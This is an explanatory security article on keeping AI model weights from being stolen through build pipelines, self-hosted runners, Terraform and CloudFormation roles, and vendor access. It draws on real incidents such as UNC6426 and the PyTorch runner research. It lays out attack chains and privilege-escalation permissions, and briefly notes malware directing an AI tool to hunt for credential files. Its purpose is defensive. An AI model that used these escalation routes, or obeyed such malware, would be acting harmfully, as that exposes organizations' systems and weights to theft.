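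### Why machine-learning projects run their own machines

GitHub's standard runners have no GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. A project that needs to test code on GPUs often connects its own machines to GitHub as self-hosted runners, especially if it already owns the hardware or must support several kinds of chip. Projects also do this to keep large model files near the machine, which is quicker than downloading them for every test.

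GitHub-hosted runners execute each job in a clean virtual machine, which GitHub destroys afterwards. A self-hosted runner with the default setup keeps running and accepts the next job. A malicious job can leave a program running in the background, or replace a tool that later jobs use, to capture valuable credentials when a later job has them. Files also remain on the disk unless someone deletes them, so a model checkpoint downloaded for one test may still be there when later jobs run.

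The machine may also have its own cloud access. A company that rents a machine from AWS can attach a role to it, and programs on the machine can normally get that role's credentials from a local service. They don't need an identity token, so the conditions in a GitHub trust policy don't apply.

Suppose Example Lab has a GPU runner that any repository in the organization can use, and the runner's attached role can read checkpoints. An intruder who can edit the documentation website's workflow can send a job to that runner and read the checkpoints. Example Lab has already narrowed the deploy role, but that doesn't prevent this attack. A permission graph that includes only GitHub's federated roles would miss this path, because it goes from the repository to the runner and then to the runner's role.

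Self-hosted runners are also often inside the company's private network. Allowing access to weight storage only from that network is a good defense against forged tokens, but it doesn't block malicious jobs on runners inside it. Those jobs can also try to reach internal systems that aren't accessible from the internet, such as a training cluster's management page.

### The 2023 research on GitHub, PyTorch and other projects

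In 2023, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how serious this could be, using one of GitHub's own public repositories. Khan wrote in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that the repository held the code for building the disk images that GitHub's hosted runners start from, and that it had reusable self-hosted runners attached. By default, GitHub required approval only for pull requests from people who had never contributed, and Khan became a contributor by correcting a single character.

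Khan had access to one of the machines for five days. This access included administrator credentials for an internal system that managed virtual Macs, and Khan believed a malicious change could have reached the images GitHub's customers used. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward. GitHub had long recommended self-hosted runners only for private repositories, but Khan found that several large organizations ignored this advice.

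Khan and John Stawinski, a researcher at the security company Praetorian, then looked for other exposed projects and found thousands, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. One was PyTorch, the software framework behind many of today's AI models, whose runners accepted jobs from earlier contributors without approval. Through those runners, the researchers obtained AWS keys and GitHub tokens, some of which gave access to more than 93 repositories. They could have replaced PyTorch's official releases and perhaps changed its main branch.

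Khan and Stawinski reported the problem to Meta, which had created PyTorch, in August 2023. Meta said in October that it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. They also reported exposed runners at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and at DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models. Praetorian put the total rewards from the wider campaign at more than $250,000.

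These were demonstrations by researchers, and the AWS keys at PyTorch were stored secrets. Federation would have removed those keys, but the intruder would still have had access to the machine. A sabotaged PyTorch release could also have been worse for AI developers than a stolen key, because they run PyTorch on the machines that hold their weights.

### Grafana Labs and the case for single-use runners

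Malicious code was running on self-hosted runners at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, within about a minute of the first TanStack uploads. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records the code leaking credentials at 19:21 UTC. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed were affected but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used the missed credential to begin copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay. The company found no unauthorized access to customers' production systems, and the security company Mandiant found no sign of tampering in the code delivered to users.

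The account does not show that reusing machines made the breach worse. The same malware on a GitHub-hosted runner would have had the same access to the secrets that GitHub gave the job. The table shows which dangers depend on the type of runner:

| What a malicious job can do | GitHub-hosted | Self-hosted, reused | Self-hosted, single-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take that job's secrets and tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
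| Interfere with later jobs on the machine | No | Yes | No |
| Use a cloud role attached to the machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the company's internal network | Not by default | Often | Often |

A single-use runner accepts one job, after which the owner destroys or completely resets the machine. Configuring GitHub's runner program to accept only one job is not enough if the same machine then registers again with its old disk. Resetting a small virtual machine takes little time, but an expensive GPU server sits idle while it reloads its software and test models. That delay probably explains why some teams reuse their machines.

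Single-use runners don't limit what a job can do with the machine's role or network. It is safer to give the machine no role and have each job obtain one through federation, because a trust policy then controls which jobs get access. If the machine needs a role, that role should not allow it to read weights or change permissions.

Approval rules help with outside pull requests. Khan and Stawinski's findings suggest requiring approval for everyone outside the project, including people who have already contributed typo fixes. The person approving has to read changes to build scripts and workflow files as well as to the program itself. Approval would not have helped Grafana Labs, where the problem was a malicious library rather than an outside pull request.

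The strongest measure is to keep public repositories separate from anything internal. Example Lab could move its public demos to a separate GitHub organization and test them on GitHub-hosted runners. If a demo needs a GPU, its runner can go in a cloud account that contains only publicly released models and that no internal role trusts. Grafana Labs has begun dividing its repositories among organizations and is moving archived ones to an organization where GitHub Actions is turned off. Example Lab could do the same with its abandoned demos.

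### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

One of OpenAI's build jobs ran malicious code before the TanStack attack. On March 31, attackers used a maintainer's hijacked npm account to release malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), one of the company's GitHub Actions workflows downloaded and ran one of these versions. The workflow had access to the certificate that proves a Mac app, such as ChatGPT Desktop, comes from OpenAI.

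OpenAI judged from the timing and order of the job's steps that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. It blamed two faults in the workflow, which referred to outside code by a movable label and set no minimum age for new packages. Scanners reliably detect the first fault.

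A minimum age makes the build ignore any package version released in, say, the past three days. This works because people usually find malicious packages quickly, but it depends on someone else finding them first and can delay an urgent fix. GitHub's own update tool now waits three days by default, except for security updates. Checking a package's publisher is no substitute, because TanStack's malicious versions came from TanStack's own release job.

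The TanStack malware later infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and intruders used them to take credentials from the company's code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was still introducing a minimum age for packages, and these devices did not yet have the new settings. The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps, which the company replaced. OpenAI temporarily restricted its code-deployment workflows and found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials, or that the attack had compromised its production systems or intellectual property.

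The same campaign hit Mistral, the French AI developer. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, counted more than 160 compromised packages across the campaign. Mistral (2026) said the malware had affected a developer's device and led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models. The malicious versions were available for about three hours. The JavaScript versions did not work, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux machines. Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure.

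Mistral normally released the Python package through trusted publishing. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the malicious version bypassed this process and that the repository had no matching commit or release run. This suggests that some other credential could still publish the package. Companies that adopt federation for cloud access can make the same mistake by leaving the old keys active.

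The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, claimed much more. They offered about 450 Mistral repositories for $25,000 and described them as 5 gigabytes of internal code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Mistral confirmed to reporters that the attackers had compromised a code management system. But it said the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* listed the names of some of the advertised archives and found no public evidence that the files came from Mistral.

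Even if TeamPCP's description was accurate, it was offering source code, not weights. Five gigabytes would hold a model of about 2.5 billion parameters at two bytes each, which is far smaller than a leading model.

In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) reported with OpenAI's permission that an AI-driven workflow in the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have let outsiders take over publishing of the Codex npm package.

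No public case shows an intruder taking a developer's private weights through a build job or a self-hosted runner. Intruders have completed the earlier steps, including running code in an AI developer's build job and, in the UNC6426 intrusion, using a poisoned package to get into a company's cloud account. The worms of 2026 were built to collect passwords and keys from as many victims as possible, and copying terabytes from one victim would have been slower and more conspicuous. The companies' findings of "no evidence" also depend on the completeness of their logs, which outsiders cannot check.

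## Deployment pipelines that can change access to weight storage

An intruder who gets code into a build job can do whatever the job's role allows. For many jobs, that means publishing a package or restarting a server. Jobs that manage the cloud account are far more dangerous. They are part of infrastructure as code, in which a pipeline (a series of build jobs) changes the account to match text files that engineers write.

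Two common tools for this are Terraform, which works with all the large clouds, and CloudFormation, AWS's own service. Terraform first downloads the plugins and shared configuration that the files refer to. Its `plan` command then previews the changes needed to make the account match the files, and `apply` makes them. CloudFormation reads a file called a template and manages the resources it describes as a group called a stack.

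The approach has security benefits. The files keep a history of every change, and a second engineer can review each one. AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* recommends using a pipeline for critical resources, and engineers then need little permission to make changes by hand. But the pipeline's role needs the permissions the engineers gave up. If the files describe a storage bucket, its encryption key and the roles that use them, the pipeline must be able to create roles and rewrite the policies on the bucket and the key.

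### How permission to deploy becomes permission to read

Example Lab's infrastructure role can't read stored objects, but it controls who can. AWS's *Default key policy* warns about the same risk for encryption keys. A key administrator can't decrypt anything, but can give anyone access, including themselves, by changing the key policy or creating a grant (a separate permission to use the key).

The default key policy also lets the account's ordinary permission policies control access to the key. Anyone who can attach a permission policy to a role can let that role decrypt files without changing the key policy, so an alarm on key policy changes would not go off.

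These are the main AWS permissions to look for in a pipeline's role:

| Permission | What it lets the pipeline do |
|---|---|
| `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | Change who can read the bucket |
| `kms:PutKeyPolicy` or `kms:CreateGrant` | Let any identity decrypt, including its own |
| `iam:AttachRolePolicy` or `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` | Add permissions to a role |
| `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | Change who may take on a role that already reads the weights |
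| `iam:PassRole`, plus permission to start a machine | Run code on a machine that has a more powerful role |
| `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` | Replace the code of a small cloud program that already has a more powerful role |

Each of the first two rows gives access to only one part of weight storage, either the bucket or the key. The other rows can give access to both, though some depend on what is already in the account. For example, replacing a program's code gives no access unless the program has a role with the relevant permissions and something runs it.

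The table is far from complete. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogs 65 combinations of AWS permissions that let one identity gain more access. Of these, 27 were not detected by any of the open-source tools Datadog evaluated. AWS also keeps adding services, which create new combinations. A developer who starts with a powerful role and removes the permissions known to be dangerous will therefore probably miss some. Starting with no permissions and adding those the pipeline needs is safer.

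CloudFormation normally acts with the permissions of whoever calls it, but if an administrator attaches a service role to a stack, CloudFormation uses that role instead. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* warns that anyone who can operate on the stack can use its service role, even without the `iam:PassRole` permission. A pipeline whose own permissions only let it update one stack may therefore have administrator access through that stack's role.

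### Code review as the access decision

Suppose an engineer at Example Lab proposes this change:

```diff
  weight_readers = [
    "serving-cluster",
+   "nightly-evals",
  ]
```

The reviewer sees that the change gives a test job the data it needs, and approves it. Once the pipeline applies the change, anyone who can alter what the test job runs, including the people who write its libraries, can potentially copy the weights. The approval was the decision to grant that access, though the reviewer may have considered it a routine code review.

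According to HashiCorp's *Security model*, HCP Terraform trusts the configuration files in a connected repository and does not check whether the author of a change was authorized to make it. Companies can add automated policy checks, such as one that rejects publicly accessible storage buckets, but HashiCorp says these are guardrails and not a security boundary against malicious actors.

Example Lab could require its security team to approve every change to the file that lists which roles can read the weights. This helps with honest mistakes, but a change to a different file could give another role broad permissions that include the weights. Updating a shared module's version number can also bring in hundreds of lines of code that don't appear in the change under review.

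### The UNC6426 intrusion

In 2025 an intruder that Google calls UNC6426 used a deployment role to go from one developer's stolen token to full control of a company's AWS account in less than 72 hours. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the attack, based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, but does not name the company.

On August 24, 2025, an unknown group added malware to Nx, a popular npm package for building software. An employee of the victim organization then opened a code editor with the Nx Console plugin, which was also involved in GitHub's breach the following May. Opening the editor triggered an update that ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub personal access token, a credential that lets programs act as that person, and posted it in a public GitHub repository. It also tried to get an AI tool on the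 employee's computer to search for files likely to contain credentials. The group used the token later that day.

UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub organization two days after the first compromise. It ran a tool that plants malicious pipelines to extract secrets, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account. On the third day after the compromise, it used that account and the federation between GitHub and AWS to get temporary credentials for a role named Github-Actions-CloudFormation.

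That role could create stacks containing new roles. UNC6426 created a stack solely to make one role with AWS's full administrator policy. As an administrator, it copied files from the company's storage buckets, decrypted application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. It also renamed the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company noticed three days after the initial compromise and quickly removed the intruder's access.

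Google blames the deployment role's excessive permissions and does not say that the role's trust policy was faulty. The trust conditions may have been sound, since UNC6426 was working from inside the victim's GitHub organization.

Nothing suggests that the victim was an AI developer or that the buckets held model weights. If the buckets had held weights, copying them over a fast connection might have added less than an hour to the attack, so a company that notices an intruder on the day of the theft may be too late to stop it.

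### What would have stopped UNC6426

Google recommends controls for most stages of the attack:

| Link in the chain | Recommended control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A plugin update runs malware | Block installation scripts, or run them in a sandbox | The malware does not run, or finds little to steal |
| The stolen token opens the company's GitHub | Use tokens that expire soon and cover only specific repositories | The thief reaches fewer repositories, for less time |
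| UNC6426 starts two days after the token leaks | Watch public sites for leaked credentials | The company can cancel the token before UNC6426 starts, though perhaps not before the first group uses it |
| The deployment role creates an administrator | Remove its permanent permission to create roles and attach policies | The intruder is left with the deployment role's own permissions |
| The administrator copies stored files | Refuse requests from outside trusted networks | Stolen credentials do not work from the intruder's machine |

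Google also recommends an alert when a pipeline creates an administrator role. Few legitimate deployments do that, so the alert should produce few false alarms, but someone has to respond within minutes.

The fourth control is the most valuable for weight storage because it works no matter how the intruder got in. Google adds that a pipeline that only updates existing infrastructure should be allowed to update stacks but not create them. That isn't enough by itself, because an intruder could add an administrator to an existing stack if the stack's service role can create roles, as AWS's warning about service roles implies. The ban on role creation therefore has to cover service roles too.

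Google's advice for its own cloud needs similar care. Google suggests that the build job act through a second identity with only the roles needed for deployment, and gives `roles/storage.objectAdmin` as an example. That role lets the job read every object in the buckets it covers, so it is a poor choice if any of those buckets could hold model weights.

Whether the network restriction in the last row is effective depends on who can remove it. If its settings are inside the account, an intruder who becomes an administrator there can change them.

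### Separate roles for previewing and applying changes

Many teams have their pipeline run `plan` when someone opens a pull request and post the resulting preview of the changes for the reviewer. This seems safe because a preview is not supposed to change anything.

But Terraform runs code to produce the preview, including plugins and any outside programs the configuration calls. HashiCorp's *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation* (2023), a notice about a different flaw, explains that Terraform treats its configuration as trusted during both `plan` and `apply` and does not try to defend against malicious plugins. A pull request's code can therefore run with cloud credentials before anyone has read it.

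HashiCorp advises customers to treat permission to preview changes as equivalent to permission to write. *Terraform Cloud token abuse turns speculative plan into remote code execution* (McBride, 2025) describes a simulated attack on a client that used Terraform Cloud, now called HCP Terraform. The testers could not apply changes directly to their target infrastructure, but they could preview them, and they used a preview to obtain the credentials for the client's cloud accounts.

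The remedy is to use two roles. HCP Terraform includes the phase of the run in the subject claim, so each role can accept one phase:

```text
Preview role:  organization:example-lab:project:serving:workspace:inference:run_phase:plan
Apply role:    organization:example-lab:project:serving:workspace:inference:run_phase:apply
```

HashiCorp's issuer sets the phase in each token, so code running in a preview can't obtain one for the apply role. But this separation is easy to lose. HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* explains that a phase without its own role falls back to a shared one, and a trust policy that ends in `run_phase:*` accepts both phases.

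A "read-only" preview role should be able to read settings but not fetch or decrypt stored objects. Otherwise, anyone who can open a pull request might be able to read the weights.

Even with two roles, a preview can read every variable and secret that the pipeline gives it. Atlantis, an open-source program that runs Terraform from pull requests, has the same problem. Atlantis' *Security* says that requiring approval before `apply` is not enough, and suggests three ways to protect the preview:

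- Install approved plugins in advance and block outgoing network traffic. The preview still has to contact the cloud, so someone must maintain the exceptions.
- Run a private plugin registry. This gives the company control over which plugins are available, but also another server to look after.
- Check the files, or have a person approve them, before the preview runs. The reviewer then has to judge the change without the preview, which exists to make that job easier.

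McBride instead recommends policies that allow only listed plugins and data sources. These policies would catch careless changes, but HashiCorp's warning about policy checks applies to them too. HCP Terraform also normally checks such policies after the preview, by which time malicious code would already have run.

### Limits on role creation

If a pipeline cannot create roles or attach policies, an attacker cannot use it to create an administrator, as UNC6426 did. But most new services need a role, so engineers have to wait for someone else to make it. Google suggests granting the permission for a limited time, after a second person approves. That works well when infrastructure changes are occasional, but a team that deploys 20 times a day would probably start approving requests without reading them.

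AWS's *Best practices for configuring identity-based policies for least-privilege CloudFormation access* describes a compromise, the permissions boundary, which caps what a role's own permission policies can grant. Example Lab could let its pipeline create only roles whose boundary excludes weight storage. Engineers could then add services without waiting, but the restriction would hold only if the pipeline couldn't edit or remove the boundary. AWS also advises limiting which service roles a pipeline can pass to CloudFormation.

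A boundary on new roles doesn't limit the other permissions in the table, such as rewriting the bucket's policy, so those permissions should belong to a different pipeline.

### A separate pipeline and account, with denials from above

Example Lab already keeps its weights in a dedicated account, but it lost most of the benefit when it let the deploy role assume the infrastructure role there. It should remove that permission and move the storage configuration to a small repository with its own pipeline, which only a few people can change. The pipeline that releases software would then have no access to the weights account.

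This means maintaining a second pipeline, and product teams must ask another team for access to a model. The delay seems tolerable, since the list of programs that read the weights should change much less often than the software does.

An organization-level denial protects against a mistake in that account. On AWS, a service control policy limits what identities in the organization's accounts can do, whatever their own permissions allow. An administrator of one member account can't remove it. Example Lab could attach a policy like this to the weights account:

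```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/weight-reader"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "s3:PutBucketPolicy",
        "kms:PutKeyPolicy",
        "kms:CreateGrant",
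        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
        "iam:DeleteRole"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/storage-pipeline"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule stops every role in the account except the weight-reader role from decrypting. The second lets only the storage pipeline change the bucket and key policies. It also stops anyone else from changing who may assume the two exempt roles, or from deleting one of them and creating a replacement. Under these rules, an administrator role like the one UNC6426 created could not read the encrypted weights but could still delete them.

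Denials like this can easily break legitimate workloads. AWS requires permission to decrypt when a program uploads a large encrypted file in parts, so any role in the account that saves checkpoints would need an exemption too. Example Lab should first test the policy on an account without live models.

Service control policies affect only identities in the organization's accounts, so an outside account that already has direct access to the bucket and key would keep it. If Example Lab also manages these policies with Terraform, the pipeline that can remove the denial gives administrative control over weight storage too, and it needs at least as much protection as the storage pipeline.

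### State files

Terraform keeps a state file that records the resources it manages and their settings. The file may contain the password or token of a program that can read model weights, though not the weights themselves. HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration* explains that marking a value as "sensitive" only hides it on screen. Terraform still stores the value in the state file, and anyone who can open the file can read it.

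*SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes an attack on a customer of the security company Sysdig. The intruder stole proprietary software and then tried to use a Terraform state file to reach the victim's other AWS accounts.

Permission to edit the Terraform state file is also dangerous. *Hacking Terraform State for Privilege Escalation*, by the security company Plerion, shows that someone who can change the state but not the source code can still make Terraform delete or replace resources using the pipeline's permissions. A permission graph should therefore have an edge from everyone who can write to a state file to the role of the pipeline that uses that file.

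Newer versions of Terraform can use a secret without storing it. *Secrets in Terraform State* (Fee, 2026) reports that this became possible in two steps, in November 2024 and February 2025. The service's plugin must support it, and engineers have to rewrite their existing configuration. OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, can encrypt the whole state file. Encryption protects a stolen copy, but Terraform and OpenTofu must both read the state to preview a change, so malicious code that runs during a preview may be able to read it too.

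AWS's *Protecting sensitive data in the Terraform state file* recommends keeping state in the central account where a company manages its secrets. State for weight storage is safer in a separate location that only the storage pipeline can read and write, because an administrator of the central account could otherwise tamper with the state the pipeline relies on. But other teams then can't look up the weight bucket's details in shared state, so the storage team has to pass them on by hand.

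## Vendors with standing access to a developer's cloud accounts

Example Lab can reduce the permissions of its own pipelines, but another company runs the software that uses the lab's audit role. Such arrangements are common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that organizations had a mean of about ten AWS roles for outside vendors and a median of three. Datadog sells cloud monitoring, so it is one of these vendors.

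### How a vendor takes on a customer's role

A vendor that tracks cloud spending needs to know which machines its customer is running. A monitoring vendor collects logs and measurements, and a security vendor compares the account's settings with a list of known mistakes. Backup and data-analysis vendors need the stored files themselves. Some products also make changes, such as closing a bucket someone accidentally made public. A CI provider is also a vendor, but with federation it signs tokens for the customer's jobs and does not take on a role itself.

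In the usual arrangement, as AWS describes it, the vendor gives the customer its AWS account number. The customer creates a role whose trust policy names that account and whose permission policy lists what the vendor may do, then sends the vendor the role's identifier. When the vendor's software needs access, it requests temporary credentials for the role from AWS. It doesn't need an identity token because it already has an AWS identity.

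The older alternative to a role was to give the vendor a permanent key. Datadog Security Labs' *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024) tells vendors not to ask for one. A role's credentials expire, but the vendor's software can request new ones at any time until the customer deletes the role or changes the trust policy.

Most trust policies name the vendor's account in a line that ends with "root". This line covers the whole account, and the vendor decides which of its programs and employees can use the customer's role. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* points out that a reader could mistake "root" for one powerful administrator.

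### Two customers of one vendor

Suppose Example Lab's security vendor is a company called Example Audit. If the vendor's service is careless, an intruder can get Example Lab's data from it without breaking into either company:

1. Example Lab gives Example Audit the identifier of its audit role.
2. The intruder signs up with Example Audit as a new customer, Trial Co.
3. When the service asks for Trial Co's role, the intruder enters the identifier of Example Lab's role, which is not a secret.
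4. Example Audit's software requests that role. AWS grants the request because it comes from the account that Example Lab's trust policy names.
5. The software inspects Example Lab's account and displays the results on Trial Co's page.

This makes Example Audit a confused deputy, a service tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. Praetorian rated the flaw low to medium if the vendor can read only settings and billing data, and probably critical if it can read or write stored files. An attacker might be able to extract a terabyte of weights through a backup product that lets customers restore files to a location of their choice, but is unlikely to do so through a security dashboard.

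### The external ID

AWS's remedy is the external ID, a value that the vendor sends with each request and that AWS compares with the one in the trust policy. In the example from AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, the vendor assigns 12345 to one customer and 67890 to another. With those numbers, Example Lab's trust policy would contain this condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "12345" }
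}
```

If Trial Co enters Example Lab's role, Example Audit's software sends 67890, because it is working for Trial Co. AWS then refuses the request.

The check works only if Trial Co cannot change its number, so the vendor has to generate the IDs and make sure that no two customers share one. If customers chose their own, Trial Co could choose 12345.

The check also works only if the customer adds the condition. AWS advises vendors to try to assume each new role without the correct ID, and not to store the role's identifier if the attempt succeeds. Datadog Security Labs suggests repeating the test on a schedule, in case someone later edits the policy.

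AWS does not treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can see it. But Praetorian wants vendors to protect it like a private key and keep it out of their logs. AWS is right as long as the vendor's software works properly, because knowing Example Lab's ID does not let Trial Co send it. Secrecy helps if the software has a flaw. A long random ID is hard to guess and takes no extra effort, so there is little reason to use a guessable one such as 12345.

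Each AWS account should also have its own ID. Praetorian found that companies with 50 or more accounts often wanted to share one ID across them. If the vendor's software is faulty, an intruder who learned the shared ID from a low-security account could use it to reach the account that holds the weights.

A vendor whose software runs in another cloud uses federation, which has no external ID, so the customer has to check something else. In February 2024, two instructors at the training organization SANS reported a confused-deputy flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which can inspect AWS accounts from Azure. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Hartman later explained in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that one customer's security findings could, under certain conditions, reach outsiders. SANS recommends adding a condition on a customer-specific value, such as the session name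 or a claim in the token.

These checks don't help if an intruder controls the vendor's systems, because the vendor's own software sends the right value. Praetorian notes that the vendor's AWS logs also contain the role identifiers and external IDs of all its customers.

### When the deputy is one of AWS's own services

AWS's own services also act for many customers. For example, CloudTrail records activity in an AWS account and saves the logs to a storage bucket. If the bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write to it unconditionally, another AWS customer who knows the bucket's name can have CloudTrail write their own logs there, because the policy checks only that the request came from CloudTrail, not which customer set up the logging.

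Because AWS's services state whom they are acting for, a bucket's policy can check this:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" }
}
```

This condition allows the service access only when it acts for account 111122223333. A stricter condition, `aws:SourceArn`, limits access to requests made for a single resource in that account, such as one CloudTrail configuration.

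Unwanted logs are mostly a nuisance, but some services read files. If Example Lab let such a service read the weight bucket without a source condition, a stranger might be able to use the same service to fetch the weights.

A resource control policy can apply the check to every bucket in an organization, so teams don't have to remember to add it themselves. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 55 percent of organizations limited access to trusted accounts or networks in some way, usually in the policies of individual buckets, but only 0.4 percent used resource control policies to do it.

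A fault in AWS Amplify, a service for building web and mobile apps, showed what can happen when a similar condition is missing. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) describes how Amplify created roles for an app's users. Another AWS service, Cognito, signed those users in and issued tokens identifying them. The trust policy accepted tokens only from the app's own identity pool, meaning its group of users. This condition checked the token's audience rather than `aws:SourceAccount`, but it had the same purpose.

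If a developer removed the app's sign-in feature, Amplify deleted the condition and left the role trusting Cognito. Anyone could then create an identity pool in their own AWS account and use it to take on the role. Developers often removed the feature for ordinary reasons, such as switching sign-in systems, and Amplify did not warn them. The role kept its permissions, which in some accounts included full access to storage.

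Amplify behaved this way from August 2019 to January 2024. For about a year before that, its command-line tool created roles that were open from the start.

Datadog's researchers found the problem by collecting more than 8,000 role identifiers from public code and testing them. More than 90 percent of the open roles had similar names, which led the researchers to Amplify. Three of the open roles belonged to AWS's own code samples.

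AWS corrected the command-line tool on the day Datadog reported the fault, but that didn't fix existing roles. In February and April 2024, AWS also began refusing requests from other accounts to assume those roles. This protected customers who were unaware of the problem, whereas AWS left old GitHub roles working. Refusing was probably easier for Amplify, since hardly anyone would want a stranger's identity pool to use their role. An identity pool in the same account can still assume a faulty role if the pool allows an older sign-in method, so companies that have used Amplify should check for faulty roles and for pools that allow that method.

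Other clouds have similar flaws. Codekeeper's *'Confused Deputy' Vulnerabilities Found in Azure and Google Cloud* reports one that researcher Justin O'Leary found in an Azure backup service. The flaw let someone who was only allowed to manage backups take full control of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together.

### How many vendor roles are unsafe

In 2020 Praetorian tested 90 vendors that used roles and found that 37 percent handled external IDs wrongly, typically by letting customers choose or edit their own ID. Another 15 percent displayed an ID that looked fixed, but their servers accepted a different one if the customer altered the request. Together, these two groups made up about half of the vendors. Most of the vendors sold cloud security products, and many had been hiring security testers for years.

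Praetorian reported the flaws to the vendors, so many have presumably fixed them. A customer can still check for the obvious version of the flaw by trying to edit the ID during setup.

Datadog's 2024 figures come from vendors' customers. Among the thousands of organizations sampled, 2 percent of vendor roles did not require an external ID. That is reassuring, but it does not show whether the vendors handled the IDs correctly, which would take another test of vendors like the one in 2020. Datadog's 2026 edition has no newer figure for vendor roles.

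Excessive permissions were more common. Datadog found that 10 percent of vendor integrations could read all the data in the account or take it over. Customers sometimes grant such permissions because they follow the vendor's own instructions. In an older Wiz study, *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access*, more than 10 percent of the vendors asked for `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which lets the holder add new permissions to a role. One of them, Spot, may need broad permissions to manage customers' machines, but Wiz said no vendor should have `iam:PutRolePolicy` without limits.

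According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, 53 percent of organizations had outside accounts that could take on critical excessive permissions. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* adds that 14 percent exposed more than three-quarters of their cloud resources to such accounts. These include partners' and contractors' accounts as well as vendors'. Tenable sells a product that looks for such accounts.

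Tenable's 53 percent isn't directly comparable to Datadog's 10 percent because Tenable counted organizations and Datadog counted integrations. If each vendor role had an independent 10 percent chance of being overprivileged, a company with three roles would have about a 27 percent chance of having at least one overprivileged role, and a company with ten would have about a 65 percent chance.

### What "read-only" access includes

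AWS offers ready-made permission policies that vendors can ask customers to attach. Two of them, ReadOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit, have reassuring names. But read-only access only stops a vendor from changing anything, not from copying model weights.

| Policy | Stored files | Secrets it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | Can read files in every bucket | Database records and stored parameters, which often include passwords |
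| SecurityAudit | Reads buckets' settings, not the files in them | Machines' startup scripts and the settings of small cloud programs |
| A custom list | Can read files only if the list allows it | Depends on the list |

Datadog Security Labs advises vendors to avoid both ready-made policies. AWS can change them at any time without notice, so a customer who reviews one today may be granting different permissions next month.

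ReadOnlyAccess does not normally include permission to decrypt files with a key that the customer controls. A vendor with only this policy therefore could not read weights encrypted with such a key unless the key policy also allowed the vendor's role to decrypt them. Files under the storage service's default encryption don't have this protection.

SecurityAudit is much safer for weight storage but can still give a vendor indirect access to it. Engineers sometimes put passwords or keys in a machine's startup script, and anyone who can read the script can use them. If the machine loads weights, those credentials may open weight files that the vendor cannot open with SecurityAudit alone.

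SANS argues that a product that looks for faulty settings should be technically unable to read the customer's data. Other products, such as those that search files for personal information, need to open files but have no obvious reason to open model weights. A customer can limit these products to a list of buckets that excludes the one holding the weights.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 an intruder used access held by one vendor, Salesloft, to take data from many of its customers. Salesloft's product Drift provides an AI chat agent for companies' websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a stored credential that let it act for the customer on that service.

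Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of Mandiant's investigation. The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, copied code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later entered Drift's AWS environment, took Drift customers' tokens and used them to read data in the connected services.

Salesloft has not shown that the intruder reached AWS through the GitHub workflows. CyberScoop noted that the company had also not explained how they got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in that AWS environment.

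Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruder used the tokens against hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that the intruder was searching the stolen support records for passwords and keys that might give access to other systems. An AI developer's support records could also contain such credentials, even if the chat agent had no connection to the developer's cloud accounts.

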